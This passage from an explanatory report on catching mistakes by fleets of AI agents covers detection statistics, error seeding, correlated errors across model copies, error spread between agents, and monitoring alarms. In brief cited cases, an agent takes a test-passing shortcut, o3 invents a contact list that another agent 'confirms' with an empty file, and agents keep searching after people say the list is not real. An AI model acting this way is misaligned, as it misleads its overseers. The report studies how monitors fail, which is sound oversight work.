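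The 38.3% figure can't be applied directly to a fleet of agents, because the incidents include slow responses and failed deployments at one company, and most happened before fleets of agents were common. The figure also doesn't show how late people reported the incidents. Still, an operator can easily calculate the same share for a fleet. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes a dashboard that tracks automatic detection alongside the time to detect. If customers report most of a fleet's mistakes, the time to detect depends on when they happen to look.

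A system can fail while every measurement in use looks normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) names this situation in its title and cites a study in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Bajaj sorts incidents by how people discover them. An immediate failure sets off an alarm within minutes, and people notice a delayed failure within hours or days. They find a silent failure only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 19 (53%) were silent.

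The sample is small and selected. Even if Bajaj had drawn the 36 incidents at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The incidents come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, which over-represent failures that lasted long enough to harm someone. At least one of the paper's six classes of failure is silent by definition, which raises the total. The full set of 50 incidents includes synthetic composites, so the count of 36 is the better figure.

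Bajaj's category of AI failures is also loose. The opening examples include Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon was conventional software, but it does illustrate a silent failure, because investigators treated its figures as correct and the errors persisted for years.

Bajaj says a failure can go unnoticed because no available signal could have revealed it, or because a suitable check existed but nobody had installed it. This distinction is more useful to an operator than the percentage. In three of the six classes, Bajaj attributes most of the deployment failures to the lack of an installed check. For the wrong addresses, such a check might compare each new address with the customer's original request.

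### Why average times mislead

*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report for Google by Štěpán Davidovič, argues against relying on averages of measurements such as detection times. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Davidovič used statistical analysis and a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a random experiment many times. He concluded that mean times to recovery and mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends.

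The main difficulty is that a few long incidents dominate the average. In an example from ClickHouse, three incidents lasted 45, 20 and 250 minutes. Their average is 105 minutes, which is far from all three. Without the longest, it would be 32.5 minutes.

Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post about software incidents, compares two patterns in how long incidents last. The two are hard to tell apart from an average alone. In the first, most incidents last close to the average of 15 minutes, and very long ones almost never happen. In the second, one minute is the most common length and longer incidents are steadily rarer, but incidents of 100 minutes or more are still realistic.

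The same problem makes it hard to tell whether detection has improved. Suppose detection times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, so most delays are short and a few are very long. If the median is 10 minutes and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 1.5, the mean is 10 × e^(σ²/2), or about 31 minutes.

Suppose the operator installs a better alarm that shortens every delay by 10%, then compares the average delay for 100 mistakes before the change with the average for 100 mistakes after it. In almost 40% of these comparisons, the average would go up because one or two long delays happened to fall in the second group, and the operator might then remove an alarm that works.

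### The mistakes that miss the window

An average doesn't show the longest delays, which determine whether staff can still undo a mistake. The table compares the lognormal pattern with an exponential one that has the same mean. In the exponential pattern, the chance that someone notices a mistake in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has gone unnoticed.

| | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
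| Mean delay | 31 min | 31 min |
| Median delay | 21 min | 10 min |
| Time by which someone has noticed 95% of mistakes | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 58 min |
| Time by which someone has noticed 99% of mistakes | 2 h 22 min | 5 h 28 min |
| Still unnoticed after 3 hours | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Still unnoticed after 4 hours | 0.04% | 1.7% |

For the exponential pattern, the share of delays longer than t minutes is e^(−t/31). For the lognormal pattern, it is 1 − Φ(ln(t/10)/1.5), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For a four-hour window, t is 240.

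The lognormal fleet looks better on a typical day because someone notices half of its mistakes within 10 minutes. But about 1 in 60 of its mistakes would still be unnoticed when the four-hour window closes, about 40 times the other fleet's rate of 1 in 2,400.

The full test also counts the time taken by the steps after detection. If these take an hour, someone has to notice the mistake within three hours. In the exponential pattern, 0.3% of mistakes go unnoticed past this deadline, compared with 2.7% in the lognormal one.

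Long delays also cause a disproportionate share of the damage. In the lognormal pattern, the 1.7% of mistakes that go undetected for more than four hours account for about 27% of the total undetected time. If wrong changes continue at a steady rate, these mistakes also account for about 27% of the wrong changes made before detection. In the exponential pattern, mistakes that go undetected for more than four hours account for about 0.4% of both.

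These figures are only an illustration, and which pattern fits a real fleet has to be measured. A long tail is plausible because some mistakes are much harder to notice than others. A mistake that nobody has noticed after three hours is probably one of the harder ones and may well stay hidden for several more. ClickHouse also describes incident times as heavily skewed, with many short incidents and a long tail.

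An operator's past records may not include any of the rare long delays. Even if the lognormal pattern is correct, a list of 50 detected mistakes has a 42% chance of containing no delay above four hours. A list of that length with no such delays is therefore weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

For variable data, the O'Reilly chapter uses percentiles, such as the time by which staff have detected 95% of incidents, and examines outliers separately. An operator of agents can add a more direct measure by calculating, for each kind of action, the share of mistakes that staff repaired before the window closed.

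### What undiscovered mistakes do to the figures

A mistake's detection time can't be measured until someone finds it, so every average of detection times leaves out the mistakes nobody has found, including those with the longest delays.

Suppose a fleet of AI agents makes 100 mistakes at 9 a.m. on Monday. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, staff have found 60 of them, after an average of 40 minutes. A report that day based only on those 60 would give the average time to detect as 40 minutes. But the other 40 mistakes have gone unnoticed for 24 hours each. Even if staff found all of them at that moment, the average over all 100 would be 10 hours.

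The median doesn't have this problem here, because staff have already found more than half of the mistakes. The operator knows when they found the fiftieth, whatever happens to the rest. The operator can't yet know when staff will have found 95%, and should report that time as "more than 24 hours".

Recent figures are especially likely to look too good. If a mistake happened three days ago and staff already know about it, they took at most three days to find it. Mistakes from the same day that take longer to find are not yet in the data. A growing fleet of agents makes this worse, because a larger share of its mistakes is recent. Detection times may therefore seem to fall from last month to this month even though nothing has improved. For a fair comparison, the operator can count only mistakes that staff found within a fixed period, such as a week, and wait until every mistake in both groups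 is at least a week old.

This correction still leaves out mistakes that nobody finds. An operator that has only real mistakes to study doesn't know how many there were, so it can't calculate what share staff found.

### Planting known errors

The operator can get round this problem by planting errors on purpose. Software engineers have long used the same idea, under the name error seeding, to estimate how many faults a program still contains. For a fleet of agents, it could work as follows:

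1. Write a set of realistic wrong changes, such as a valid address for the wrong customer.
2. Insert them at random times among the fleet's ordinary changes, and keep a secret list of them.
3. Record when staff, customers or alarms notice each one.
4. Remove any that remain before they can do harm, and count them as missed.

The operator knows exactly when each planted error began, so the first timestamp is no longer a guess. The operator also knows how many errors were planted, so the calculation includes the ones nobody noticed. If the window is four hours and the remaining steps take one hour, the figure to report is the share of planted errors that someone noticed within three hours.

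The results also give a rough estimate of how many real mistakes remain. Suppose staff find 60 of 100 planted errors, and find 30 real mistakes during the same checks. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, staff found about 60% of the real ones too, so there were about 50 in total and about 20 are still undiscovered.

The estimate of 20 depends heavily on the assumption that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. People tend to plant errors they can imagine, and they may already have checks for those. If real mistakes are harder to find, the estimate is too low. Copies of past mistakes that went unnoticed for a long time make better test cases than invented ones, because they resemble the errors that existing checks missed.

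Planted errors must also be safe. An operator can plant wrong addresses in the accounts of invented customers, or use real records and block the parcels from leaving. These precautions can distort the measurement. An invented customer never complains about a missing parcel, so the test measures only detection by staff and alarms. If customers report many of the fleet's real mistakes, the operator has to measure separately how long those reports take to arrive. The people and AI systems that check the changes should not be able to recognise the planted errors, for instance from a suspicious account name.

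An operator cannot tell from isolated errors how quickly staff would notice a mistake that many instances share. Staff may notice it sooner because it produces many wrong changes and finding any one of them could start an investigation, or later because a wrong result may look normal when every instance produces it. To test this, the operator can plant the same fault in a batch of changes and record when someone first notices one and when someone realises the others are related.

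A small test can rule out only a high rate of missed errors. If staff notice all of 100 planted errors in time, the true share of misses could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. To show that the share is below 1%, staff would have to notice about 300 in a row. These limits apply only to errors like the planted ones, under the conditions of the test, so the test should include some errors at night and at weekends.

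## Counting the damage when many instances share one mistake

Once an operator has estimates of D and W, counting the damage is mostly multiplication. If N instances each make r changes an hour and a share p of these is wrong, the number of wrong changes when the last instance stops is

N × r × p × D.

If D is longer than W, the number already past undoing is

N × r × p × (D − W).

For the example fleet, with its 120 wrong changes an hour and four-hour window, the formulas give these totals:

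| Exposure time (D) | Wrong changes when the fleet stops | Already past undoing | Still reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| 6 hours | 720 | 240 | 480 |
| 12 hours | 1,440 | 960 | 480 |

The number of reversible mistakes never rises above N × r × p × W, which is 480 here. After four hours, that number stays the same while the fleet adds 120 permanent mistakes an hour. An operator who judges an incident by the length of the repair list would therefore think it had stopped getting worse.

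N and p have to describe the mistake in question, because the fleet's averages can be far off. Suppose a wrong exchange rate makes every change wrong for three hours. The fleet then makes 36,000 wrong changes, instead of the 360 expected from its average error rate of 1%. Repairing them at ten seconds each would take 100 hours. If this happened in one three-hour period out of 100 and the fleet made no other mistakes, its long-run error rate would still be 1%.

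### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose each of the 200 instances has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average two fail each day, whether they fail independently or together. What differs is how far a single day can depart from the average, which the variance measures:

variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of instances, p is the chance that each one fails, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

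The variance formula adds two kinds of term. Each instance contributes p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of instances contributes ρp(1 − p). 200 instances give 200 terms of the first kind and 39,800 of the second, so the pair terms can make up most of the variance even when the correlation is weak. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Chance that none fail | Chance that 20 or more fail |
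|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 13% | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.4 | 75% | About 3% |
| 1 | 2 | 19.9 | 99% | 1% (all 200 fail) |

The two chances in the middle row hold if failures follow a beta-binomial distribution, a common model in which the failure rate varies from day to day.

About once a month, the fleet with a correlation of 0.1 loses 20 or more instances. But it has no failures on three days out of four, so on most days it looks safer than the independent fleet, and an operator who compared the two over an ordinary week would probably prefer it.

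An operator can estimate ρ from past failure counts. A standard deviation of 6.4 means a variance of about 41, which is 20.9 times the 1.98 expected from independent failures. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 199 gives 0.1. If the records contain no day when many instances failed together, this estimate will be too low.

### What the instances have in common

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, a 2026 paper on combining language models, represents each model's tendency to err as a factor common to all the models plus noise specific to each one. Adding more instances averages out the noise but leaves the common factor. In a fleet, the common factor can have at least five sources.

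| Shared component | Example of a shared mistake | What would make the instances differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It reads 03/04 as 4 March when customers mean 3 April | A second model |
| Instructions | An ambiguous line leads instances to cancel subscriptions that customers wanted to pause | Separately written instructions |
| Tool | After an update, a payment tool reads amounts in cents instead of euros | An older version for some instances |
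| Credential | One access key lets every instance write to the live database instead of a test copy | Separate keys with narrower rights |
| Data source | A price list is out of date | A second, independent source |

Each remedy covers only its own row. Two models from different companies will both use a wrong price if they read the same list.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the effect of giving a false input to every agent with that of giving it to only one. They used three Qwen models, six ways of organising the agents, and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The rest of the group can often make up for one misled agent, but not when all of them start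 from the same false fact.

Shared instructions can also lead different agents and models to make the same mistake. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave one specification to coding agents from several companies and ran the 48 resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs by different agents, or in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same cases. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both conditions required finding the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many programs computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

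In the same experiment, majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group could outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases because at least two members shared the fault.

### How often language models make the same errors

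*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards: Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and another with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were both more accurate.

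Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different metric, CAPA, which measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models. Both studies cover models available by early 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

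Most fleets run many copies of one model, and copies make even more similar errors than different models do. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions asking for rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The copies answered separately, so they did not influence one another, but on any one question their answers varied independently around the same wrong value. The models were small and often wrong by a factor of more than 100, so stronger models may behave differently.

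A group of n with correlation ρ is worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent opinions. The denominator is the same factor that appears in the variance.

| Group | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one small model | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different small models | 0.591 | 1.7 |
| 9 models from 7 families | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges, some from the same family | 0.36 | 2.6 |

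The third row comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which the models decided whether one sentence follows from another. The last row comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops. In Kohli's main test, the panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member, a difference that could be due to chance. But the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, so even a group worth fewer than three votes can be useful.

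These studies gave every model the same questions, whereas the instances in a fleet usually handle different customers or files, so an operator should not use 0.906 as the fleet-wide correlation in the variance formula. Two copies that would both misread the same unusual address do no shared damage if only one ever sees such an address. The high figures apply when several copies judge the same case, or when many cases have the same difficult feature. If a shop starts selling to a country with unfamiliar postcodes, a weakness that used to cause occasional errors can suddenly affect thousands of orders.

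### Mistakes that spread from agent to agent

So far the number of wrong changes has grown at a steady rate. It can grow faster if agents use each other's output, because one wrong record can then produce several more. If wrong records double every 20 minutes, one becomes 8 after an hour, 64 after two hours and 512 after three. In general, the number of wrong records grows by a factor of 2^(D/T), where D is the elapsed time and T is the doubling time.

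Stopping quickly matters much more when errors double. Stopping 20 minutes earlier would cut the wrong records from 512 to 256, but in the steady case it would cut the wrong changes only from 360 to 320. Half of the 512 records are also less than 20 minutes old, so most can still be undone. The original error is the first to become permanent, and it may keep producing new errors if staff repair only its copies.

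The doubling can't continue indefinitely, because the example fleet makes only 4,000 changes in 20 minutes. Starting from one wrong record, growth has to slow after about four hours, when there are 4,096 wrong records.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for whether an error spreads. In each round, an agent that holds an error passes it with probability β to each agent that reads its output, and drops it with probability δ. If every agent reads the output of k others, an error that few agents hold will spread when kβ is greater than δ.

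For example, let k = 4, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. The number of agents with the error grows by a factor of 1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1 each round, so it doubles in about seven rounds. If each agent read only two others, the factor would be 0.9 and the error would die out. Raising the correction rate δ to 0.5 would have the same effect.

To test how errors spread, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six agent frameworks they tried, every agent adopted it, even in some groups that had a reviewer. In two frameworks organised around a coordinating agent, an error that began with the coordinator reached all agents, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 16% of agents in one and 10% in the other. An operator with limited time should therefore check the coordinator's output first.

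Planting the notice in the instructions probably made it more persuasive than an ordinary mistake. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as a message instead, it usually reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs.

Passing work between agents can also appear to reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, with each agent revising the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27, while factual accuracy fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769. But the published averages imply that the same three models always worked in the same order, and the last had the best score. The improvement may therefore come partly from the choice of the last model rather than the revision.

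*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) also found differences between models. Groups of some small models became confident in known falsehoods however they were connected, while groups of four other models rejected the false claims. An operator therefore can't assume a fixed doubling time and has to test how the fleet's own model reacts to a wrong input.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an established belief was harder to remove than to prevent. Reid and colleagues describe an error that persisted in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof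 that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The group's mix of different models was not enough to stop the error.

### Whether a shared mistake is easier to notice

When many instances share a mistake, people have more chances to notice it. Suppose each wrong change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of prompting a report within the hour. With 120 wrong changes, the chance of at least one report is about 11%. With 12,000, a report is practically certain. Some shared failures are even more obvious, such as when a common access key expires and 200 instances may stop working at once.

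This advantage disappears if the wrong changes look normal. A plausible but outdated price may have only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of prompting a report within the hour. Across all 12,000 changes, the chance of at least one report in that hour is then about 1%.

Comparing instances with each other doesn't solve this problem, because an alarm that looks for the odd one out won't go off when all of them are wrong in the same way, and it may flag the only instance that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. When all nine models in Kohli's main test agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of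 similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. The reference answers in Kohli's test were the majority views of 100 people on sometimes ambiguous sentences, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible.

A checker built on the same model as the agents may miss the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

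Even a conventional automatic check can repeat the same mistake. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a check on groups of eight answers to the same question. The check's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group, so eight results provided about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Using a different model as the checker may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised the share to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from the difference between the two models.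 The study is also small and has a single author, and even the mixed pair missed more than two in five errors.

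## Checking a stream of actions too large to read

Even a checker that recognised every error could catch only those in the changes it read, and people can read very few of a fleet's changes. A reviewer who spends a minute on each change checks 60 an hour. The example fleet makes 12,000 an hour, so one reviewer sees 0.5% of them. Reading them all would take 200 reviewers working without a break, one for every instance.

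### What one reviewer catches

Suppose the reviewer picks changes at random from those the fleet has just made, and recognises every error in them. The reviewer reads one change in 200, so on average the first wrong change caught is the 200th the fleet makes. At 120 wrong changes an hour, that takes 100 minutes.

It can take much longer. The chance that the reviewer misses all of the first k wrong changes is 0.995^k, which is about 5% when k is 600. So one time in twenty, the fleet makes at least 600 wrong changes, over five hours, before the reviewer catches any. The window for the first wrong change closes after four hours.

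The average of 200 wrong changes before anyone catches one doesn't depend on the error rate, but the time taken to make them does. The fleet would make 200 wrong changes in 10 minutes if 10% of its changes were wrong, but would take almost 17 hours if 0.1% were. A more reliable fleet can therefore do the same damage before anyone catches an error, but because it does so more slowly, more of that damage will be permanent.

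Reviewers also miss errors in the changes they do read. The table shows what happens if the reviewer recognises only half of them.

| | Recognises every error | Recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong changes up to the first one caught | 200 | 400 |
| Average time | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |
| Number and time in the unluckiest 1 case in 20 | About 600; 5 hours | About 1,200; 10 hours |
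| Chance of catching nothing in four hours | 9% | 30% |

An operator can also use the window to work out how fast a reviewer must check changes. If the steps after detection take an hour, the reviewer has three hours to catch at least one error. To have a 95% chance of doing so, a reviewer who recognises every error would have to check about 100 changes an hour, and one who recognises half of them would have to check about 200. These figures assume that the reviewer checks changes as the agent makes them. Working through yesterday's backlog adds a day to every detection time.

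### Noticing that errors have become more common

Catching one error often doesn't justify stopping the fleet. If 1% of changes are normally wrong, a reviewer who checks one change a minute will find an error every 100 minutes on average. The operator needs to know whether errors have become more common, and a single error isn't enough evidence of that.

Suppose the fleet normally gets 0.1% of its changes wrong, and a faulty new instruction raises this to 1%. A standard way to notice the rise is a cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. It keeps a running score:

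1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each checked change, add 2.30 points if the change is wrong and subtract 0.009 if it is right.
3. If the score falls below zero, put it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit.

The points measure how strongly each result suggests that the error rate has risen. A wrong change is ten times as likely at a 1% error rate as at 0.1%, so it adds ln(10), or about 2.30 points. A right change is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts about 0.009 points, the size of ln(0.990/0.999). It takes about 254 right changes to cancel one wrong one. In normal operation, about 1,000 changes pass between errors, so the score keeps falling back to zero. After the rise, only about 100 changes pass between errors, so the score climbs.

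Resetting the score to zero stops good work from building up credit. Without this step, a month without trouble would leave the score far below zero, and a new fault could run for a long time before the score rose back to zero.

The limit sets the trade between delay and false alarms. A low limit gives a quick alarm, but two or three unlucky errors in a row may set it off. Both *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) and Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, use a formula by the mathematician Gary Lorden for the shortest average delay that any alarm can achieve when false alarms are very rare:

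average delay ≈ ln(checks between false alarms) ÷ average points per check after the rise

In this example, the average after the rise is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905, or about 0.0141 points per check. The table shows the formula's results for an operator who accepts one false alarm every 83 hours.

| | Computer checks every change | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Checks an hour | 12,000 | 60 |
| Checks between false alarms | About 1,000,000 | About 5,000 |
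| Natural logarithm of that number | 13.8 | 8.5 |
| Average delay in checks | About 980 | About 605 |
| Average delay in time | 5 minutes | 10 hours |
| Wrong changes made by then | About 10 | About 1,200 |

The reviewer needs fewer checks than the computer because the same 83 hours contain fewer chances for a false alarm, but each check takes the reviewer 200 times as long. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 160 checks to the delay, which take the computer 49 seconds and the reviewer 2.7 hours.

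The formula is approximate, and it overstates both delays when false alarms are this frequent. A direct calculation gives average delays of about three minutes for the computer and three and a half hours for the reviewer. In effect, the reviewer reports a problem after finding two wrong changes within about 250 checks, which produces a false alarm roughly every 90 hours. In about three cases out of ten, the reviewer takes more than four hours to find the second wrong change.

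### When the automatic check is worse than the reviewer

The comparison assumes that the computer and the reviewer recognise errors equally well, but a careful person may recognise many more. By the same formula, a computer that recognises half of the errors takes about 10 minutes to raise an alarm. One that recognises only 1 in 100 takes about eight hours, which is still slightly faster than the reviewer. A computer that reads every action can make up for poor recognition, unless it can't recognise the fault at all.

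Wrongly flagging good changes also slows the alarm. If the computer recognises every error but also flags 1% of the correct changes, the alarm takes about 23 minutes instead of five. Those false flags add about 120 items an hour, which is twice what one reviewer can handle if a person has to look at each one.

Detectors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. Itkin tested alarms that read a language model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to detect when the model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the made-up passages they caught, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of the passages at the start. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detectors' score, which used less than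 a quarter of the evidence in the measurements.

A cumulative-sum alarm also needs an accurate baseline for normal operation, and changing the model can make that baseline invalid. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated an alarm on healthy runs of one model and applied it to another model doing the same kind of task. The alarm went off on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones no better than chance. After Dubey recalibrated it on the new model, it separated the two fairly well. An operator should therefore measure the normal error rate again after changing the model or its instructions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that the old alarm limits are of little use until enough new data has been collected.

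### What to measure

A computer that checks every change needs something it can count or compare. The table lists four kinds of signal an operator can use.

| Signal | Example | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions of each kind | Deletions per minute | A script that deletes far more than usual | The wrong records deleted at the usual rate |
| Totals of inputs against outputs | Refunds approved and refunds paid | Missing, duplicated or altered amounts | The right amount paid to the wrong person |
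| Complaints | Missing parcels per 1,000 orders | Harm that nobody thought to measure | Errors that customers haven't noticed or don't mind |
| Comparison with an independent record | A new address and the customer's own message | Values that look valid but are wrong | Faults in the record itself |

Counts take the fewest resources and are often the fastest check. A limit on deletions per minute could have raised an alarm within seconds of the start of the 103-second deletion described earlier. Complaints are the slowest, because a mistake usually has to affect someone first. They are still worth counting because customers judge the result and can notice problems the operator didn't anticipate.

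Dubey's experiments support comparing totals. One check used the figures returned by an agent's tools to recalculate the total the agent reported. It caught 60% of failed runs and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy ones, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy ones. Adding a second check, which confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call, raised the share of failures caught to 96%. The results were similar on 120 later runs. However, the agents used small models, and the tasks had totals that a program could recalculate. The true false-alarm rate could also still be almost 5%, because only 63 healthy runs were tested.

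In a separate test, Dubey asked another language model to judge the agents' steps. That model caught about 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged about 5% of the healthy cases. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where the agent had received corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted cases in the same set of runs, so an operator may gain more from combining different kinds of check than from improving one.

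Agents can write checks too, but *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) found that these checks often miss failures. In the experiments, agents wrote programs to do a task and, for some programs, checks to warn when the programs' assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure when a program scored less than half its normal score. In four of the five kinds of task, checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures.

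A much simpler rule worked better where the program had access to its own results. The rule raised the alarm when the number of successes fell below half of normal, and it missed only 7% to 9% of the failures in the two arcade games and a simulated computing service. It couldn't be used in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, because the program had to compile a daily report there and got no feedback on whether the report was correct. A general monitor that had learned from normal runs missed 61% of the failures in AppWorld. In the other three tasks, the monitor missed at most 18%, but it also raised the alarm in more than half of the cases where a change left the program working.

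Codex missed some failures because of how the researchers had described the job. When they told it that its checks were the only thing that would call it back to repair the program, the share it missed in AppWorld fell from 95% to zero. Three other models still missed at least 84% when given the same explanation. An operator can easily add this explanation, but should test the resulting checks with planted errors.

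The failures in this study were also large. A rule that triggers only when successes halve would miss a rise in the example fleet's error rate from 0.1% to 1%, because 99% of the changes would still be right.

### Mistakes that leave every measure normal

Suppose agents sort building inspection reports into "repair needed" and "no action", and mark the usual number for repair but choose the wrong buildings. The number of actions is normal and every report is accounted for. Nobody complains, because the owners of unsafe buildings don't know that the inspector found a problem. The operator has no independent record of the right answers, and can find the mistake only by having someone who understands inspections read the original reports.

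*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes two real mistakes of this kind from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents carry out ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

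The other mistake can happen when an agent labels the video frames in which a fly's leg is on the ground. The agent may use two programming languages, one that counts frames from zero and another that counts from one. If it overlooks this difference, every label will be off by one frame, but the code will run without an error and the graph will still look plausible.

The lead researcher used a quick check in the same task. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the lines for the left and right legs on a graph should rise and fall in opposite directions. If they don't, the agent is probably plotting the wrong data. Only someone who knows how flies walk would think of this check, and it wouldn't reveal the one-frame error, because shifting both lines by the same amount leaves them alternating.

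### Auditing, live monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh divide human oversight into auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent before it starts. Auditing revealed the shortcut with the single fly, but it can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. If each of the example fleet's 200 instances produced one such log an hour, reading each hour's logs would take about 100 hours.

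Live monitoring gives people the same mass of information while the agent is still acting. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing a few signals that help someone recognise a serious failure in time, rather than showing every step. They argue that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it, the same point Wiener made about the off switch.

Steering includes limiting which files an agent can use and explaining how to do the task. It can prevent mistakes that people anticipate, so that nobody has to notice them later. The laboratory debated how much to explain. With short instructions, the agent had to guess more of the method, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. Detailed instructions made the run more expensive and left the scientists with much of the work they had wanted to delegate.

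The fieldwork shows how such errors escape attention, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The laboratory ran agents on test tasks and examined the results afterwards, so the study also offers little evidence about supervising hundreds of instances at once. Scientists have an unusually strong reason to check an agent's method as well as its results. A shop may care only whether the agent found the right address, though a shortcut that found it by luck may fail on the next thousand orders.

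### Where to spend the checks

The case for live monitoring is strongest where an agent could do harm before a later audit. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* in 2025. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. Its main argument is that agents act directly on their surroundings, so their failures can cause harm before anyone reviews the output.

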